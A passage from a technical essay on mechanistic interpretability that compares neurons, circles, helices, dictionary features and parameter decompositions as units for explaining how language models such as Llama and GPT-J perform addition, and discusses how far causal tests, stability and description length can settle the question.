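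Another objection is that the method relies on each piece being unnecessary most of the time. The mechanisms that people most want to understand, such as one for planning, might be in use on nearly every token. The method can find mechanisms that are almost always active, such as the attention pieces for recent tokens, but it can separate two mechanisms only if some inputs need one without the other. A modular addition network with five frequencies uses all five on every sum, so its decomposition should contain about ten pieces that are always necessary, in directions that need not match the five circles. That would still look very different from a long list of rules that each apply to a few sums.

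Neurons could benefit from the way Bushnaq and colleagues group pieces. They choose the grouping with the lowest cost

$$\sum_i s_i\,(\log_2 k+\alpha\,r_i)$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is how often the model needs group $i$, and $r_i$ is the number of pieces in it. The first term is the cost of naming a group and the second is the cost of describing its contents, with $\alpha$ setting the balance. Suppose that there are 10,000 groups, that $\alpha$ is 10, and that the model needs two single pieces equally often. Merging them then pays if each is necessary on at least about 60% of the inputs that need the other. The calculation uses only a record of which parts matter when, so researchers could apply it to neurons as well. Arora and colleagues had to group their neurons by hand.

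### A possible test on addition

None of these studies decomposes arithmetic in a language model. Their language-model examples concern attention patterns, pronouns, brackets, emoticons, web-page styling and two lines of Python. A model with 67 million parameters would also be a poor subject for a study of addition. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that closing brackets may be one of the few tasks simple enough for it to do well.

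Decomposing all of Llama would take a lot of compute, but Vigouroux and Sharkey developed a version that covers only the mechanisms for chosen inputs. It trains on these target inputs and ordinary text at the same time. On the target inputs, a few pieces have to reproduce the output even when an adversary removes the remainder $\Delta$. On ordinary text, $\Delta$ stays fully in place and can hold everything that the target inputs never use. Without the ordinary text, the pieces can take arbitrary values outside the target inputs, and removing them has unpredictable effects.

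In the same four-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the mechanisms for CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces. A model built from these pieces alone behaved much like the original on CSS but failed on every other language they tried.

They also studied a 12-layer model that completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Some of the 248 pieces they found were specific to one of the two completions. They chose two pairs of these and swapped the output directions within each pair. The model then wrote "pd" for numpy and "np" for pandas, while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is strong evidence that these pieces do what they appear to do, because the training had not optimised them for such a swap, although recalling a memorised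 abbreviation is much simpler than computing a sum.

The obvious place to test addition is the MLP block in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, where 28 neurons do much of the computation. Researchers could use sums and calendar questions as the target inputs and decompose only this block, as others have done with a single layer of GPT-2-small. If the block contains a bag of heuristics, many pieces should each be necessary for a narrow set of sums. If it adds angles, a few pieces should be necessary for almost every sum, and each should involve several of the 28 neurons.

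A known weakness of the method is that a narrow choice of inputs can merge or cut mechanisms, which could distort the result. Decomposing the four-layer model on the numpy and pandas prompts gave only 77 pieces, although the same prompts use 1,708 pieces of the full decomposition. In a toy network, Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a matrix that passes a whole plane through unchanged. They recovered only a slice of the plane with one target input, but all of it with three. A decomposition based on too few sums could likewise cut a circle into slices that look like narrow rules.

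The second weakness is that the decomposition can miss mechanisms that duplicate others, because training rewards using few pieces. This would make the model look tidier than it is. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small transformer with two attention layers, either of which could copy a number on its own, and the decomposition missed many of the attention pieces. They also found preliminary signs of missing duplicates in the CSS decomposition. Overlapping heuristics duplicate one another in the same way, so some of the rules that support "158" could end up in $\Delta$. Ablating the pieces in the full model would help to reveal this, because the missed rules would still support the answer.

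### Training a model to have simple weights

Researchers can also train a new model whose weights are easy to follow, instead of dividing the weights of a finished one. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections to trace. Small circuits in such models can still be misleading, as the six pieces for "her" were. Forcing most weights to zero also changes what a model learns, so orderly neurons in a sparse model would be weak evidence about the neurons in Llama.

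## What the cases share and how to choose a unit

The table compares the cases on the three questions raised by the word "artefact".

| Computation | Units | Do the neurons do the work? | Is there a shorter description in other units? | Do narrow rules show that there is no algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, small networks | Neurons, Fourier features, cosets | Yes | Yes, one formula gives nearly every neuron's rule | No, the algorithm is known |
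| Arithmetic, Llama-3-8B | Neurons, digit circuits | Yes, without 320 of them accuracy on addition falls from 92.0% to 0.3% | Probably for last digits, unknown for the rest | No |
| Addition, GPT-J | Neurons, helix | Yes, 1% of them are enough for 80% of prompts | Yes for the numbers, unknown for the step that adds them | No |
| Addition, Llama-3.1-8B | Neurons, circles, transcoder features | Yes, without 28 of them accuracy falls from 95% to 24% | Yes, six periods organise the 28 neurons | No, the neurons seem to add angles |
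| Addition, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Dictionary features | Not tested | Not found, the features follow narrow rules too | Undecided, the rules form a connected graph |
| Line breaks, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Dictionary features, curves, attention heads | Not tested | Yes, one curve replaces ten features | No, crude heads add up to an orderly count |
| Verb agreement, Llama-3.1-8B | Neurons, autoencoder features | Yes, about 200 of them | No, feature circuits are about as large | Undecided |
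| Legal moves, OthelloGPT | Neurons, board directions, autoencoder features | Partly | Yes for the board, not found for the rules that update it | Undecided |
| Pronouns and brackets, four-layer model | Parameter components | Not tested | Not compared | Undecided |

Wherever researchers tested the neurons, the neurons mattered at least in part. The cases differ much more on whether a shorter description exists.

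Most of the orderly descriptions come from tasks with a known formula. A researcher who knows the sum or the character count for every input can average the activations for each value and look for a curve. Nobody has such a formula for choosing a verb form or a pronoun, so the lack of an orderly description there may be due to the model or to our not knowing what to plot. Modular multiplication looked disorderly until Nguyen sorted the numbers by their exponents. But knowing the formula isn't always enough, since OthelloGPT works out the board with rough local rules even though Othello has one short rule for legal moves.

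The layer matters too, since narrow rules near the output may only turn a finished answer into a token. The heuristic neurons in Llama-3-8B come from layers 16 to 31. If that model performs addition in layer 18, as the closely related Llama-3.1-8B does, most of those layers come after it has computed the sum. The rough rules in OthelloGPT are better evidence for heuristics, because some operate in layer 1, long before the model chooses a move.

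Finally, some accounts have passed harder tests than others. The strictest test replaces the neurons' real values with predicted ones. The account of the small modular addition networks passed it, the accounts of GPT-J and OthelloGPT passed it in part, and nobody has run it on the neurons in either Llama model.

### Causal effect

Ablation and patching give higher scores to units that the model relies on, but the result can depend on the method. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with those from other inputs.

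Causal tests can also support several explanations at once. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows this in networks small enough to check every candidate. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every circuit, meaning every subset of the neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these, they looked for ways to label the neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that agreed with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 536 such labellings on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations of the same network.

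They also worked in the opposite direction. They wrote down two ways of building XOR from simpler gates, then searched for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as those gates would. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm, so even a perfect score on an intervention test did not identify the algorithm.

The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

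XOR is an extreme case, however, because it has only four possible inputs, and many labels fit four observations. When the researchers trained a network on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations per function fell, at least up to four functions. A language model uses the same weights for very varied text, which should exclude many accidental explanations. The researchers also required only that each circuit work in isolation, and requiring that the network fail without it would probably have eliminated some circuits.

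Yet the problem does not disappear in larger models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. A large model has so many possible circuits that some produce almost the same final vector. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, the small difference doesn't change the model's choice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds evidence of non-unique circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and leaves open whether circuits of dictionary features have the same problem.

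The number of alternatives also depends on the question the model is given. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of the neuron groups that a typical study would report, in language models from three families. Alternatives were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence. This is mildly reassuring for addition in Llama-3-8B, which gets 97% of sums right.

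*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) borrows a remedy from statistics, which is to repeat an analysis under every defensible set of choices and report how much the results vary. It concludes that circuit evidence is not robust to these choices. For the heuristic neurons, one could vary the comparison prompts, the ablation method and the threshold for assigning a label.

### Prediction on new inputs

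Distributed alignment search, which Feucht and colleagues used on Llama, normally searches only linear subspaces. Some representations may not be linear, so researchers might want to allow more flexible translations between the model's state and the variables of a proposed algorithm.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that the method is useless if the translation can be arbitrarily flexible. Under their assumptions, any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task. The most important assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input, and that every possible output has some internal state that leads to it. The translation can then do the computation itself, by recovering the input from the state, computing the algorithm's answer, and picking a state that makes the network give that answer.

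The test used sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first records the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to choose a name. With a flexible translation, this algorithm matched Pythia models with random weights 100% of the time, although such models can't do the task. With linear translations, the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved during training roughly as the model's performance did.

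*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) relates the theorem to older philosophical arguments that almost any physical system can count as running almost any program. The theorem shows that requiring causes in the program to match causes in the system does not block these arguments if the translation is unrestricted. Many had assumed that stricter conditions like this one would block them.

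*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear translations can combine causally unrelated features to imitate a proposed variable. With a somewhat more flexible translation, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

Testing on new inputs reveals many of these false matches. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible translation on one set of names and tested it on another, it mostly failed. This criterion therefore favours accounts that capture something general. The helix in GPT-J and the answer subspaces in Llama-3.1-8B have passed some tests of this kind.

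Prediction can mislead when the new inputs are too similar to the old ones. The flexible translation did well on new sentences as long as the names were familiar. An account can also predict outputs without describing a mechanism, as "the model adds correctly" does for nearly all of Llama-3-8B's answers to addition problems. A more useful test would be to hide all the sums between 150 and 180, fit each neuron's activations on the rest, and predict its activations on the hidden ones. A periodic formula would give predictions for the hidden sums, but a list of rules found on the other sums would have no entries for them.

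### Number of units and length of the description

Counting units rewards accounts that a reader can take in. But it treats a neuron and a helix as one item each, although a helix takes far more information to specify. The length of the whole description is a fairer measure:

$$L = L(\text{which units}) + L(\text{what they do}) + L(\text{errors})$$

The last term is the information needed to correct the account where it is wrong.

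A rough calculation shows how the measures can disagree. Suppose the reader already has the model's weights and every number takes 8 bits. Picking out one of GPT-J's 458,752 neurons then takes 19 bits. The helix needs eight directions of 4,096 numbers each, since the sine for period 2 is always zero. Kantamneni and Tegmark described each neuron's input with a formula of 27 numbers. Suppose also that each of the 28 Llama neurons needs two such formulas because it is gated.

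| | GPT-J helix | GPT-J neurons | Llama circles | Llama neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 1 | 4,587 | 6 | 28 |
| Bits to specify the units | 262,000 | 87,000 | 360,000 | 400 |
| Bits including the neurons' formulas | 262,000 | 1,078,000 | 360,000 | 12,500 |

In GPT-J, the helix is a much shorter description than the neurons by count, but a bare list of the neurons takes only a third as many bits. Once the list includes a formula for each neuron, it takes about four times as many bits as the helix. In Llama, the circles are shorter by count, but the neurons take fewer bits with or without formulas, because the model's weights already contain the directions each neuron reads and writes. A reader without the weights would need another 12,288 numbers for each neuron, which would make the circles the shorter description.

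These figures omit the errors, and the accounts cover different things. The helix account describes how GPT-J represents numbers, while the neuron account describes part of the calculation. The shortest complete account might use both, because anyone who knows the helix and a neuron's weights can work out most of the neuron's formula. Description length can also mislead, because it depends on what the reader already knows and how precisely one writes the numbers.

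Some units are also hard to describe. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used only the weights to check which tokens each feature promotes. In two Gemma 2 models, only about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent set, such as "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust", though this share depends on thresholds the researchers chose. The other features may still have a clear function, such as directing attention, but a short list of words won't describe it.

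### Stability

If a unit belongs to the model, it should reappear when researchers repeat the analysis. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tests whether dictionaries of different sizes converge on the same features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones).

To test completeness, they inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. They used eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2-small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Features without a close counterpart in the smaller dictionary mostly improved its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features had a feature for "make sure", while the dictionary with 768 had nothing similar. Features with a close counterpart mostly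 made the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice.

To test whether features are atomic, the researchers trained another autoencoder on the output directions of 49,152 features. It represented each feature as a combination of about four simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein split into pieces for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. Given only descriptions of the pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the pieces explained only 55% of the variation in the features' directions, so the features may not be just combinations of them.

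A dictionary may combine concepts because its training favours having few features active at once. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but every coloured shape then activates two. With nine features, one for each combination, every coloured shape activates only one. Haiku's lookup feature for 6 + 9 may combine a digit 6 and a digit 9 in the same way. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, but they have no method for predicting the right size.

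By these standards, an MLP's neurons are complete and do not depend on a choice of dictionary size, but the polysemantic ones are not atomic.

Retraining the model itself is a harder test for neurons. Neuron 12439 in a retrained Llama would have no special connection to neuron 12439 in the current one, so researchers have to match units by what they do. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) treats a shared function as the minimum for saying that parts of two models correspond, and similar development during training as further evidence. Its case study covers simple attention heads that attend to the previous token, in models with different random seeds or sizes. However, testing units by retraining can favour descriptions that are too general, such as the template that fits all the modular addition networks.

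### Consistency from one sum to the next

A unit could also be stable across examples of the same task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on six tasks, including two-digit addition, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the largest estimated effects. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of its examples.

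When the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the shared circuit made up a median of 89% of the units selected for an example, compared with 4% when the units were neurons. But the circuits of heads and blocks were not specific to a task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by less than one percentage point more than removing another task's circuit did. For neurons, the difference was 29 points.

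In Gemma 2 2B, the shared circuit for addition made up 41% of the autoencoder features selected for an example, compared with 4% of the neurons. Across all six tasks, circuits averaged 226 features or 2,242 neurons, and the two kinds of circuit were about equally specific and equally necessary for the tasks.

Consistency seems to favour features over neurons for addition because it favours general units. Different sums do seem to depend largely on different neurons, as we would expect from narrow rules. A neuron for sums ending in 5 should matter for about a tenth of all sums, so it can't reach the threshold of half, while a circle of period 10 matters for every sum. But a model that really used a table of narrow rules would score badly even if researchers had found its parts correctly.

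The design also exaggerates the contrast. The neuron selection was 10% of Gemma's neurons, or about 24,000, far more than the other addition studies needed. If 28 neurons took part in every sum, they would make up only about 0.1% of that selection. For features, Li and Subramani took 10% only of those whose activation differed between the prompt and a comparison prompt, or about 1,100 to 3,100. The feature selections were therefore 8 to 22 times smaller from the start, which could account for most of the difference in circuit size.

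The method for estimating effects also made a large difference. When two standard methods selected neuron circuits for the same task, the circuits shared on average only 16% of their combined neurons. Overlap was highest for addition, at 32 to 43%. A list of important neurons is therefore partly a product of the method, even when removing those neurons does real damage.

### Does a model have true parts?

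Some researchers expect that there is one right way to divide a model into parts, and there is a good case for this view. A trained model is a fixed mechanism, and two accounts that predict different results for the same intervention can't both be correct. The search for the real mechanism largely succeeded in the small modular addition networks, and perhaps it only needs better tools to succeed in language models. If a language model's parts formed a finite list that people could understand, researchers could also check every part for danger.

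Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, criticises a strong version of this view in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). That version holds that a model represents nearly everything it uses as single directions, each with a meaning that people can understand in isolation. Smith accepts that many such directions exist but doubts that they account for everything the model uses. Concepts have no natural size. For example, "dog" could be one feature or a separate feature for every breed. Some parts of a model may make sense only within a procedure, like the variable that counts repetitions in a computer program.

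Smith's deepest objection is that a system can follow a rule without representing it anywhere. A chess player's knowledge of how a knight moves may consist of many habits, with no part of the mind that represents the rule. Smith takes this idea of tacit representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It fits OthelloGPT well, because the model may have no feature for the rule about enclosing discs even though its neurons together nearly always follow it. If so, someone who expects every rule to have its own part would keep looking for a feature that doesn't exist.

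Commenters on the essay raised two points in favour of directions. One argued that when a model combines several properties and also makes decisions about them in the same layer, there is good reason for each property to have its own direction. Another said that current methods can't distinguish a model without such features from one whose features people don't understand. Smith agreed that the test is difficult. He added that the strong view seems to predict that a large enough dictionary will settle on a fixed set of features, and that he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. The results of Leask and colleagues also suggest that dictionaries don't settle on a fixed set, although they cover only one method of finding features.

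A second view is that the right unit depends on the purpose. Researchers can correct a wrong sum by copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer, without any theory of circles, but the helix is more useful for understanding why GPT-J's answers are often off by 10. Even a division that the model doesn't use can help with testing. If a model treats all sums with the same last digit alike, a tester can check a few from each group instead of all of them. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic approach as a possible answer to their own results, since an explanation may be good enough if it allows prediction and control. But any description can look useful afterwards, so researchers should state their purpose before choosing a unit.

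On a third view, several descriptions can be true at once because they describe different levels. The neurons in a modular addition network fire for narrow ranges of answers, and one formula explains why. The proponents of heuristics as basic units and the proponents of circles could both be right about the 28 neurons in Llama. For both to be right, we must be able to derive the neurons' rules from the circles, at least approximately, and interventions at one level must have the effects that the description at the other level predicts.

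This third view resolves much of the dispute about units, but it can't reconcile different algorithms at the same level. Either Llama combines the angles of two numbers, or it looks up the answer in something like a table and then writes it onto a circle. Both would produce an answer represented on a circle. To tell them apart, researchers could replace the 28 neurons' activations with values from a formula for adding angles, fitted on some pairs of numbers and tested on others. A table would be an unlikely explanation if a few shared parameters worked for the new pairs, but if every pair needed its own correction, those corrections would themselves form a lookup table.
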